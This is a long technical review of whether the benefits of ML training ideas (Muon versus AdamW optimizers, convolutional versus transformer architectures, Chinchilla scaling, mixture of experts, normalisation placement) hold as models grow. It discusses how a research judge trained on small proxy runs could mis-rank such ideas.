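In this benchmark, the speedup of the matrix-based optimizers shrank with model size but grew with the number of training tokens per parameter. Other studies disagree about the effect of longer training. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that SOAP and a variant of Muon lost some of their lead over AdamW with longer training of a 124-million-parameter model. They had tuned each optimizer on 2.1 billion tokens and mostly kept those settings for runs of up to 16.8 billion, so the settings may have suited some optimizers worse than others in the longer runs. *Optimizer Memory Schedules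 for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that Muon's speedup stayed roughly constant, between 1.4 and 1.7, over most lengths of training.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenge the decline with model size most directly, in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They used the same shapes of model, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but chose the settings for the larger models differently, and found that Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a speedup of about 1.4. They tuned carefully at the smallest size, then changed the learning rate with the model's width and depth according to a theoretical rule, and reduced weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) in proportion to width. When they kept both settings constant instead, the speedup quickly disappeared. When they used a rule for Muon that works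 well for AdamW, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters.

Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute, so an optimizer that is slightly mistuned at the largest size can lose its whole speedup. This does not settle the dispute, because Wen, Hall and colleagues had also tuned each optimizer separately, and a check at 1.2 billion parameters put AdamW's loss within 0.003 of the best they could find. But they did not run that check for the other optimizers. If the extrapolated settings were worse for Muon, mistuning would explain part of the decline in its speedup.

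Poor tuning can even reverse the apparent trend in an idea's advantage as models grow. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a variant of Muon that changes weight decay during training. With the usual settings, the variant's gain over ordinary Muon shrank as the models grew. Tuning both removed roughly nine-tenths of the gain, and the remainder grew with model size. That growth is uncertain because the trend rests on three model sizes, the largest with only 94 million parameters. Still, a judge trained on the untuned results would have learned a gain about ten times too large and a trend in the wrong direction.

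The evidence for the predicted crossover at 7 billion parameters is weaker than the evidence for the measured decline. The prediction came from fitting a separate scaling law to each optimizer. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) did the same for five optimizers in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* and found the fits unstable. When they repeated the fits leaving out one run at a time, one of AdamW's constants was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. Very different constants fitted the measured runs about equally well, so comparing constants is a poor guide to how optimizers will perform on larger models. Volkova and colleagues proposed a law in which all optimizers share the same exponents and each has its own multipliers for parameters and data. Fitted to models under 1 billion parameters, it predicted losses at 1.5 billion with less than half the error of the separate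 laws. But a fixed multiplier for data cannot shrink as models grow, so this law assumes the constant advantage that Qiu and colleagues measured. Better predictions over such a small increase in model size are only modest support for it.

Some larger runs have been done, with less careful designs. At Nvidia, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained models of up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for any one token. On 1 trillion tokens, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW even with twice the batch size, which usually makes each token count for less. They derived Muon's learning rate from AdamW's instead of searching for the best one, which if anything should have favoured AdamW. The benchmark results were mixed, with Muon ahead by 4.5 points on coding and behind by 3.3 on mathematics. This run used about 5 × 10²² operations, far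 more than any in the academic comparisons, and the loss showed no sign of the predicted reversal. It tests that prediction only indirectly, because the model read about 125 tokens per active parameter instead of 20, and Khona and colleagues did not estimate how the speedup changes with size. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all chose Muon for pretraining. Their choice suggests that Muon does not clearly lose to AdamW at their scale, though it is not experimental evidence.

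The group that first measured the decline has also tried to fix it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Hyperball, an addition to an existing optimizer that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again saved only about 10% of AdamW's tokens by their measure of speedup, while Muon with Hyperball saved 20–30%, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the team chose the settings for both runs by hand. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) attributes most of Hyperball's benefit to the effective size of its steps, and reports that changing only the learning-rate schedule can make each optimizer reproduce the other's behaviour. If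 that is right, Muon's advantage shrank in the original benchmark partly because the standard way of controlling step size became less suitable at scale, and the advantage of the idea behind Muon may decline less with scale than the benchmark suggested.

Measuring speedups in tokens rather than time also overstates the advantage of more complicated optimizers. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares AdamW and Muon in image-generating models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps at all four sizes, but its steps took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. Even at the same scale, a judge rewarded on runs of a fixed duration would learn a different ranking from one rewarded on runs with a fixed number of tokens.

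One real reversal involving Muon has been found, but it appears only after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset such as mathematics questions. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 30 to 600 million parameters with Muon and with AdamW, then fine-tuned them. They scored each model on how well it learned the new material and how much of the old it forgot. Muon's models had the better trade-off with little pretraining data, and AdamW's did with enough data. On one mathematics dataset, the switch came at 320 tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model but at only 10 for the 600-million-parameter one. At the common ratio of 20, Muon is therefore better for the small model and AdamW for the large one. The larger of these two runs takes 400 times as much compute as the smaller, but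 both are within reach of a university laboratory.

Li and colleagues measured the gap between a model's score for the correct next token and its scores for the wrong ones, relative to the spread of the wrong scores. Predictions with a higher ratio withstand more disturbance, including from fine-tuning. The Muon optimizer produced the higher ratio with little training data, but AdamW did with a lot. Muon's lead in pretraining loss also shrank as models grew, but AdamW never overtook it at any amount of data they tried. A team that uses pretraining loss to reward its judge of research ideas would therefore miss the reversal in the ratio, even if it ran its proxy experiments at the target scale.

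### Architectures with built-in assumptions

Which architecture performs better can also change with scale. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) compared convolutional networks, which have assumptions about how nearby pixels relate built in, with transformers that receive an image as patches and must learn from data how the patches relate. The convolutional networks did better when pretrained on 1.3 million images, but the transformers did better when pretrained on 300 million. Hybrids that applied convolutions before a transformer beat pure transformers at small compute budgets, but this lead vanished in larger models.

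The advantage of convolution over attention seems to disappear with scale, but the evidence that convolution's built-in knowledge becomes a handicap is much weaker than it was in 2020. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith and colleagues (2023) pretrained purely convolutional networks on about 4 billion images, with as much compute as the best vision transformers had received. After fine-tuning, their best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, which was comparable to the transformers' results. Transformers' earlier lead probably came partly from the large budgets and modern training recipes that researchers were giving them at the time.

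*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay et al., 2022) compared ten architectures for language, each trained at a range of sizes. They included the standard transformer, versions with forms of attention that need less compute, and networks that used convolutions instead. Chung, whose lecture sketched performance curves without data, was a co-author. The best architecture changed with the amount of compute, and some that did well at small sizes improved little when enlarged. The standard transformer was not the best at every size, but it improved most reliably as it grew. In some cases, rankings by pretraining loss also differed from rankings after fine-tuning, much as later happened with Muon and AdamW.

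This is the strongest support for the idea that architectures differ in scale slope. It is less clear that built-in knowledge explains the differences. Some of the architectures that scaled badly, such as the convolutional ones, embodied assumptions about language. Others were designed to save memory or computation, for example by sharing parameters between layers or approximating attention. These methods also restrict what a model can represent, but they don't build in knowledge about language.

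### Does hand-built structure predict the slope?

Within a single family of ideas, a visible feature sometimes predicts how an idea's advantage will change with scale. Goyal and colleagues compared data filters of different strictness and found that the strictest gave the largest gains in short training runs and the smallest in long ones. Vision models form a similar sequence from convolutional networks through hybrids to pure transformers, at least in the 2020 results. In families like these, the more of a method the designer fixes in advance, the less it improves with scale. A research judge could easily learn this pattern for filters, because any description of a filter includes how much it removes.

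The rule does much worse across families. Lion and Adam-mini both simplify AdamW to save memory, and both perform roughly as well as it does on small models. In the benchmark by Wen, Hall and colleagues, however, Lion fell further behind AdamW as models grew, while Adam-mini caught up. Lion's result is especially hard to square with the rule because an automated search over programs discovered Lion, so its poor scaling owes little to human ideas about learning. Muon keeps simpler statistics about a layer than SOAP does, so by the bitter lesson it ought to gain with scale, but in the same benchmark SOAP overtook Muon when there was more data per parameter.

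The famous cases also make the rule look stronger than it is, because people chose them after seeing how they turned out. Researchers remember the hand-built features that scale made obsolete, but hardly anyone now thinks of the ones that survived as structure, since features such as normalisation layers and the shortcut connections between layers became part of the standard transformer. A fair test would classify ideas by how much structure they contain, do so before anyone had measured their slopes, and then compare the groups.

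A narrower rule fits the cases better, though it is also drawn in hindsight. An idea tends to lose its advantage when it supplies something that a larger run will have anyway. Convolutions spare a model from having to learn how pixels relate, but this help matters less once the model has seen hundreds of millions of images. Filters spare a small model from coping with junk, but a large model can cope without them, and they discard text that a large run may need. Muon helps a model learn more from each token, which a bigger run doesn't do by itself, so under this rule its speedup should hold up better than a filter's gain. Results at larger sizes tend to support this, but the dispute over tuning leaves it uncertain.

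The scale bias of a judge trained on proxy runs is therefore most likely to consist of specific preferences, such as for strict filters on scarce text or extra convolutions in front of a transformer, rather than a general taste for hand-built ideas. Marking down every idea that looks hand-built would correct those preferences, but it would also lead the team to reject some ideas that work at any size.

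## Ideas whose advantage grows with scale or stays the same

A judge trained on proxy runs can also undervalue ideas that help more at larger scale. If a change saves 10% of the compute in a small run and 50% in a large one, the judge's reward reflects only the 10%. The damage depends on how many ideas behave this way, and on whether any look so poor in small runs that the judge learns to reject them.

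### Where cheaper training came from

The broadest evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that factor to particular changes. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

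| Modern choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the input to each layer | Normalising afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GELU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two older schedules | under 1.05 |

Gains like these do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" Transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, it would have needed 3.55 times the compute of the "Modern" Transformer, but it needed only 1.33 times. A judge rewarded for single changes would therefore overestimate the combined gain from several, even at the same scale.

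They then trained both transformers and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, at a range of sizes. The loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 fell as C^−0.093 for the Modern Transformer, C^−0.089 for the Retro one and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Modern Transformer's compute to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times to get within 2.5. They estimate a gap of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

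Extending the curves to 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives a 3,360-fold total gain. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better division of compute between parameters and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, the first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total.

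This is a long extrapolation from very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million, and the curves are extended over nearly five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI, a research group, described a similar extension as "heroically extrapolating" in a newsletter about an earlier version of the paper. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360, even with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations. The 88% is less sensitive to that gap, because the two changes still account for most of the logarithmic gain across that range. According to a summary by MIT FutureTech, the authors' laboratory, the figure was 91% in the earlier version, which extrapolated to the larger budgets of 2025.

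The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate as they did for the transformers, but they found little published work on scaling LSTMs and accept that better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, they trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which may have understated the transformer's advantage, because one of its main strengths is its ability to look back over long texts.

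Even if the extrapolation is right, small runs would not have led anyone to reject the transformer, because the fitted curves cross near 10¹³ operations, far less compute than any useful proxy run would use. On these curves, the transformer's lead in loss hardly changes between 10¹⁶ and 10²² operations (about 0.56 at 10¹⁶, 0.64 at 10¹⁸ and 0.56 at 10²²), while the compute an LSTM would need to close it grows enormously. A judge rewarded in units of loss would have valued the transformer about correctly. It would have overvalued competing ideas with constant compute-equivalent gains, because their gains in loss shrink with scale.

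### A rule from small runs that misdirected large ones

The other scale-dependent change in that reconstruction corrected a mistake. A team with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) studied models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that most extra compute should go into size. Under their rule, a team with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and recommended roughly 20 tokens per parameter. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to test it.

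Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute a team wastes by following Kaplan's rule if Hoffmann's scaling law is correct. It gives these figures:

| Training compute (operations) | Model size under Kaplan's rule | Tokens per parameter | Compute-equivalent gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 50 million | 67 | 1.07 |
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million | 23 | 1.01 |
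| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 8 | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 8 billion | 3 | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 1 | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 220 billion | 0.3 | 7.3 |

At 10¹⁹ operations the rules recommend almost the same model, and switching from Kaplan's rule saves 1% of the compute, which a judge could not distinguish from noise. At 10²³ operations, following Kaplan's rule wastes six-sevenths of the compute. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Chinchilla then outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. The table probably overstates the historical waste, because it is unclear how closely many teams followed the rule.

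Porian and colleagues found the cause by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting the method one step at a time. They trained models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and at each step they fitted the exponent a in N ∝ Cᵃ, where N is the best model size for compute C.

| Set-up | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.835 |
| Also counting the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 |
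| Also shortening the learning-rate warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, without the decay | 0.497 |
| Hoffmann's result | 0.5 |

Each of the main errors affected small models most. Kaplan's team left the last layer out of its compute estimate, which made the estimate about 10% too low for the larger models but about 90% too low for the smallest. The team also warmed up the learning rate over 1.57 billion tokens at every model size, which for small models was longer than the best training run would have lasted. Small models therefore needed extra text to get past the warmup, which made it look as if text mattered less as models grew. The team used the same batch size for all models too, so the smallest received only a few hundred updates. The learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann's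 team had suspected, made little difference.

Pearce and Song argue for a simpler explanation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). Kaplan's team also left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into numbers and make up much of a small model. Pearce and Song simulated data from Hoffmann's law, removed those parameters, and obtained an exponent close to Kaplan's. Porian and colleagues made a sequence of corrections and found that the way of counting explains only about 40% of the gap. In both accounts, errors concentrated in the small models tilted the trend. The corrected rule appears solid. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues deliberately altered the parameter counts behind it and found that its main results survived sizable errors.

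More runs would not have exposed the mistake, because the original method gave a precise but wrong estimate. When Porian and colleagues reproduced it, the 95% confidence interval was 0.82 to 0.85. Larger runs were not needed either, since none of their measurements went beyond 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a twenty-thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, suggests that the correction came only in 2022 because the error hardly mattered until models were huge and because finding it took many massive training runs. The table of wasted compute supports the first reason, but Porian and colleagues' success with small models counts against the second.

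For someone training a research judge, the case therefore shows the risk of extrapolating from flawed small runs more clearly than it shows a problem with small runs themselves. Well-tuned runs at several sizes would have distinguished the two rules, while a reward measured at one size would barely have done so.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It can store far more parameters than it uses on any one token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixtures of experts. They took a constant gain of 2 from earlier papers, but researchers who set out to measure the gain report that it grows with compute.

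Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, fitted a scaling law to more than 100 runs, with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters. By their law, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ operations matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Past 10²⁵ operations, far beyond their data, the factor exceeds 40. It doubles over five tenfold increases in compute, so it grows by about 15% with each one, much more slowly than the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

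Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found smaller gains with the same trend. They trained over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters, chose training settings to suit each compute budget, and predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² operations. To test this prediction, they trained a mixture that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters on each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by less than 0.01, and the mixture averaged 45.5 on benchmarks against the dense model's 44.0. This comparison is good evidence for the size of the gain in large runs, but one pair of models cannot show that the gain grew with scale.

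Estimates of the gain vary widely. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the example of a 40% saving at 10²⁰ operations, a gain of about 1.7, whereas Krajewski and colleagues calculate 20. Tian and colleagues suggest that Krajewski's team got higher figures partly because it used the same training settings at every scale and a design that activates a smaller share of its experts. The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constant in a scaling law, which would leave the gain roughly fixed as scale grows.

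Clark and colleagues (2022) had earlier found the opposite trend, predicting that dense models would overtake mixtures above about a trillion parameters. They trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. Krajewski and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both argue that this choice explains the result, because mixtures need more text than dense models to do well and the large mixtures were undertrained. In Tian's matched pair, the dense model's loss did fall faster at the start.

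How a team limits its proxy runs therefore affects how a judge will value mixtures of experts. If every run reads the same small number of tokens, the reward will favour dense models. Equal compute is fairer, since a mixture that does less arithmetic per token can read more of them. Equal time can go wrong in another way. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the comparison as

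GPU-hours for the mixture / GPU-hours for the dense model = (F_mixture / F_dense) × (R_dense / R_mixture)

F is the number of operations each model needs to reach the target, and R is the rate at which the hardware performs them. Mixtures run at a lower rate because the hardware has to move more weights and data. If a mixture needs half the operations but runs at 40% of the dense model's rate, it takes 1.25 times as many GPU-hours. A judge rewarded on timed runs with unoptimised code would learn that mixtures are a bad idea, even though the problem is in the code.

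### How common growing gains are

These examples are among the largest changes of the past decade, but a judge will mostly see smaller ones. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) compared several of these smaller changes to the transformer between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, tuning each design separately. One change, a "boundary operator", rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of an early group. Another runs the middle layers twice, either with the same weights both times (shared) or with a separate copy for each pass. A third, "growth", doubles the number of passes partway through training.

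| Design | Gain at 10¹⁸ operations | Gain at 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper, narrower transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator, two passes, shared weights | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Operator, two passes, separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator, growth, shared weights | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Operator, growth, separate weights | 1.30 | 1.55 |

These are compute-equivalent gains over a standard transformer, and some of the shared-weight figures are derived from ratios that Chen and colleagues report. Five of the six gains grow with compute, but a judge that saw only the runs at 10¹⁸ operations would still rank the designs almost correctly, because the best and worst designs keep their ranks and the designs that swap places have similar gains at both scales. The judge would do worse when comparing these designs with a different kind of idea. If Muon's speedup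 is a constant 1.4, as some optimizer studies suggest, its gain is larger than that of growth with separate weights at 10¹⁸ operations and smaller at 10²⁰.

To test whether the trend continues, Chen and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter version of the best design with eight times the compute of their largest fitted run. Its loss was 0.03 lower than the scaling law predicted. They estimate its gain at 1.8 and project a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations. Both figures compare the design with an extrapolated curve for the standard transformer, so they also depend on that curve being right.

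Whether an idea's gain grows with scale can also depend on the rest of the model's design. Chen and colleagues found that sharing weights between passes was not enough by itself to make the gain grow. But *SMELT* (2026) reports a growing gain from running the middle layers of a mixture-of-experts model twice with the same weights. The looped models saved 6.8% to 18.0% of training compute, with larger savings at larger budgets, while nearly matching the ordinary models in compute per token, total parameters and memory use. The mixture-of-experts design made this comparison possible because adding experts restored the parameters that looping would otherwise have removed. A judge that had learned from dense models might well dismiss the idea.

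Many of the ideas whose gains grow with scale relieve a limit that affects larger models more. In very deep transformers, later layers tend to change the result less and less, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the boundary operator helps by putting more of those layers to use. Transformers, unlike LSTMs, don't have to compress all earlier input into a fixed-size memory. A judge could recognise from an idea's description that it relieves such a limit, but a judge trained only on small runs would have no reason to value this.

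Constant gains are still more common, according to Chen and colleagues. The Retro and Modern transformers support this, as their exponents differ by only 0.004. With each tenfold increase in compute, the Modern transformer's gain over the Retro one would grow by about 10%, while its gain over the LSTM would nearly double. If most component changes behave like this, small runs rank them correctly, and a judge that specialises in such changes loses little by learning from small runs.

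That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, Gundlach and colleagues infer that each of the four changes has a negligible effect on the exponent, but they measured scaling only for the four combined, so a growing gain from one could have offset a shrinking gain from another. Second, all four changes became standard in large models. Teams had presumably dropped many other ideas that failed at scale, and never scaled up those that looked useless in small runs. The share of constant gains among these survivors is therefore weak evidence about the share among the untested proposals that a judge has to rank.

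### Whether larger experiments make these ideas easier to spot

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues that ideas whose advantage grows with scale take less skill to find as experiments get larger. A new idea has to beat a carefully tuned baseline, and its first implementation is usually poor. If the idea's advantage grows with compute, it can beat the baseline in a larger experiment even when the implementation has more mistakes. Forethought gives the example of a transformer in 2026, which would obviously beat an LSTM even if terribly implemented, because it might be 100 times better instead of 1,000 times better. More compute might therefore substitute for some research taste.

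The measured gains support this for mistakes that waste a fixed share of compute. Suppose a careless implementation of the transformer had needed ten times the compute it should in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. It would have looked worse than the LSTM at the easier loss target, where the transformer's gain was 7.9-fold. At the harder target, where the gain was 29-fold, it would have needed only about a third of the LSTM's compute.

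The argument is weaker when the obstacle is random variation between runs. That variation is in the loss, and the transformer's lead in loss stays roughly level between 10¹⁶ and 10²² operations. The same may be true of smaller changes. The boundary operator's compute-equivalent gain rises from 1.12 to 1.25 over two tenfold increases in compute. If the loss above the floor falls by 29% with each increase, as in the earlier examples, the operator's improvement in loss stays almost exactly the same, so it becomes no easier to detect unless large runs vary less than small ones. Over the same range, the improvement in loss from an idea with a constant compute-equivalent gain falls by half. Larger experiments therefore help mainly because competing ideas show smaller improvements in them.

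Large runs also leave compute for testing far fewer ideas, and one large run of each idea is not enough to show which gains grow with scale. Chen and colleagues needed runs at several sizes to show this.

The historical cases are mixed. The correction to Kaplan's rule came once models were large enough for the error to be expensive, as we would expect from Forethought's argument, but Porian and colleagues later showed that careful small experiments could have found the error. Clark and colleagues studied mixtures of experts at considerable scale and still concluded that their advantage would disappear, because the study fixed the number of tokens. Forethought quotes totals from the earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, including a gain of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025, but this part of its argument requires only that some gains grow with scale.

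Ideas that do harm in small runs but help in large ones would be the hardest to find. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but give no example. The ideas with growing gains described above were already at least slightly ahead in the smallest reported comparisons that gave them enough training text. That may be because researchers usually try ideas on small models first and abandon the ones that fail. A larger experiment could reveal ideas that help only at large scale, but a judge trained on small runs would advise against running it.

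## Checking whether poor tuning explains the failure to transfer

Some ideas that seem to stop helping at scale may never have helped. If the small runs used poor settings, an idea can look good only because it compensates for them, and its advantage disappears when the large run uses better settings. Poor settings contributed to Kaplan's mistaken rule and may explain much of the dispute over optimizers. If they also explain most other failures, a team training a research judge needs better-tuned small runs more than larger ones.

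### Small models are harder to tune

Hyperparameters are the settings a team chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size. Lourie and colleagues picked values for seven of them at random from wide ranges, trained a language model with each combination, and repeated this at sizes from 4 million to 268 million parameters. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

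These shares imply that a team trying four random settings has a 28% chance of getting that close at 4 million parameters and a 73% chance at 134 million. The team would need to try 16 settings to have a 73% chance with the smaller model. A margin of 0.1 is also wide compared with the effects a judge has to learn. For example, the Muon variant that disappointed in Nanochat changed the loss by less than 0.04 in nearly the same unit.

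Lourie and colleagues then fitted scaling laws to the models of 4 to 34 million parameters, using the best results from searches of different lengths. With 4 settings at each size, no law was visible. With 16 the results were still too noisy to fit, and with 64 a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. The law accurately predicted the loss of larger models only with 256 settings. Other choices mattered less. The way of counting parameters made little difference, although it had contributed to the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann. Decaying the learning rate reduced the squared error of the predictions by 98%, but the law was recognisable without it.

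Larger models seem easier to tune because fewer of their settings matter. Lourie and colleagues estimate an effective number of settings, γ, roughly the number of independent ways that changing the settings near the optimum raises the loss. As models grow, γ falls to one. If a team tries M random combinations of settings, the gap between the best loss it finds and the best possible loss shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ). Ignoring random variation between runs, a search that takes 14 runs with one effective setting takes 100 with two and about 860 with three.

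Tuning errors in small models also distort predictions for large ones. Suppose a team fits a straight line to the logarithm of the loss at four evenly spaced sizes and extends it by one step. The prediction is a weighted sum of the four log losses, with weights of −½, 0, ½ and 1 from smallest to largest. If bad settings raise the smallest model's log loss, the predicted log loss for the large model is too low by half that amount. An idea that is hard to tune in small models can therefore appear to scale better than it does. If the baseline is badly tuned instead, the idea's gain appears to shrink with scale.

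### Ideas that work as disguised tuning

The gain measured in a proxy run combines the effect of the idea with the effect of the settings:

measured gain = tuned gain + u(baseline) − u(idea)

The tuned gain is the difference in loss when both programs use their best settings, and u is the extra loss a program has when it uses worse ones. An idea can therefore earn a reward with no tuned gain, either by correcting the baseline's bad settings or because bad settings raise its loss less than they raise the baseline's.

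In the invented figures below, bad settings cost the baseline 0.05 in loss at 10¹⁸ operations and 0.01 at 10²².

| Idea | Measured gain at 10¹⁸ | Measured gain at 10²² | Tuned gain at 10¹⁸ | Tuned gain at 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised tuning | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Good but hard to tune | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Advantage that fades with scale | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

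Without tuning, the first and last ideas look identical at both scales. Tuning them and the baseline at the small scale tells them apart. A judge trained with the untuned gains at 10¹⁸ operations as its reward would learn to favour both, and to reject the only one of the three ideas that helps at 10²². Both preferences would do the same harm, but the team could correct the preference for disguised tuning without any large runs.

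In *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026) measured disguised tuning in image classifiers by testing 38 recipes that give different layers different learning rates. The recipes only lowered layers' rates, so they also lowered the network's average rate. To separate the two effects, the team trained controls that used the recipe's average rate in every layer. This uniform cut hurt all six networks when the usual rate was 0.01, but helped four of them when it was 0.1. A published layerwise schedule beat the ordinary set-up in two of the six networks at the lower rate and in five at the higher rate. Much of a recipe's apparent value therefore depended on whether the baseline's learning rate had been too high.

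On the GoogLeNet network, one recipe was 8.9 percentage points ahead of the baseline after one pass through the data but 0.7 points behind after 100. On another network, ConvNeXt, a recipe finished 3.4 points ahead of the untuned baseline but 2.4 points behind a tuned one. Tuning explains only part of the result, since the ConvNeXt recipe still beat the control with the same average rate by 6.4 points.

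Short runs were better at ranking the recipes than at comparing them with the baseline. Vysyaraju and colleagues took three recipes for each network and extended the runs from one pass to ten. The recipes kept their order in five of the six networks, but their average effect went from a gain of 1.9 points over the baseline to a loss of 2.6. These experiments varied training length, not model size, so they show how disguised tuning can mislead a team but not how often it explains failures in larger models.

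### Where normalisation layers belong

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on a question the field had already answered. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, and a normalisation step keeps the numbers in a stable range. The original 2017 design normalises after the addition (post-norm). A 2018 version instead normalises the input to each layer (pre-norm), which makes training more stable. An influential 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plenty of data. The question wasn't really settled until a theoretical analysis in 2020, and pre-norm is now standard.

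Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm and post-norm at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion parameters. They tried 128 settings for pre-norm at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried 511 settings for it at the smallest size and 512 at the middle one, but only 128 at the largest.

Before comparing the designs, they checked whether the search had come close to the best settings. Near an optimum, the losses from a random search should follow a predictable distribution. Pre-norm's losses readily followed it, but post-norm's did so only among the very best draws. Tuning pre-norm also became easier as the model grew, with many more settings coming close to the best loss. Tuning post-norm became only slightly easier, and many of its runs still clustered around a worse loss. On several simple benchmarks, models with equal loss had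 similar accuracy whichever design they used, so loss was a reasonable basis for comparison.

Pre-norm scaled better over the range of sizes tested. Beyond that range, the design predicted to do better depended on how E, the part of the loss that remains at any scale, was fitted. When each design had its own E, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better, but when the two shared one E, pre-norm stayed ahead and its advantage grew with compute. The choice matters so much because the other terms of the scaling law shrink towards zero as models and datasets grow, so E makes up most of the predicted loss at large scale.

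Sharing E is reasonable if both designs could learn everything predictable given unlimited parameters and data, because E should then reflect how unpredictable the text is, which does not depend on where the normalisation goes. But models of up to 134 million parameters provide little evidence about whether both designs could do this. Lourie and colleagues also knew which answer the field had reached. They prefer pre-norm mainly because it led within the measured range and was much easier to tune. Even that lead might be smaller with a longer search for post-norm at the largest size.

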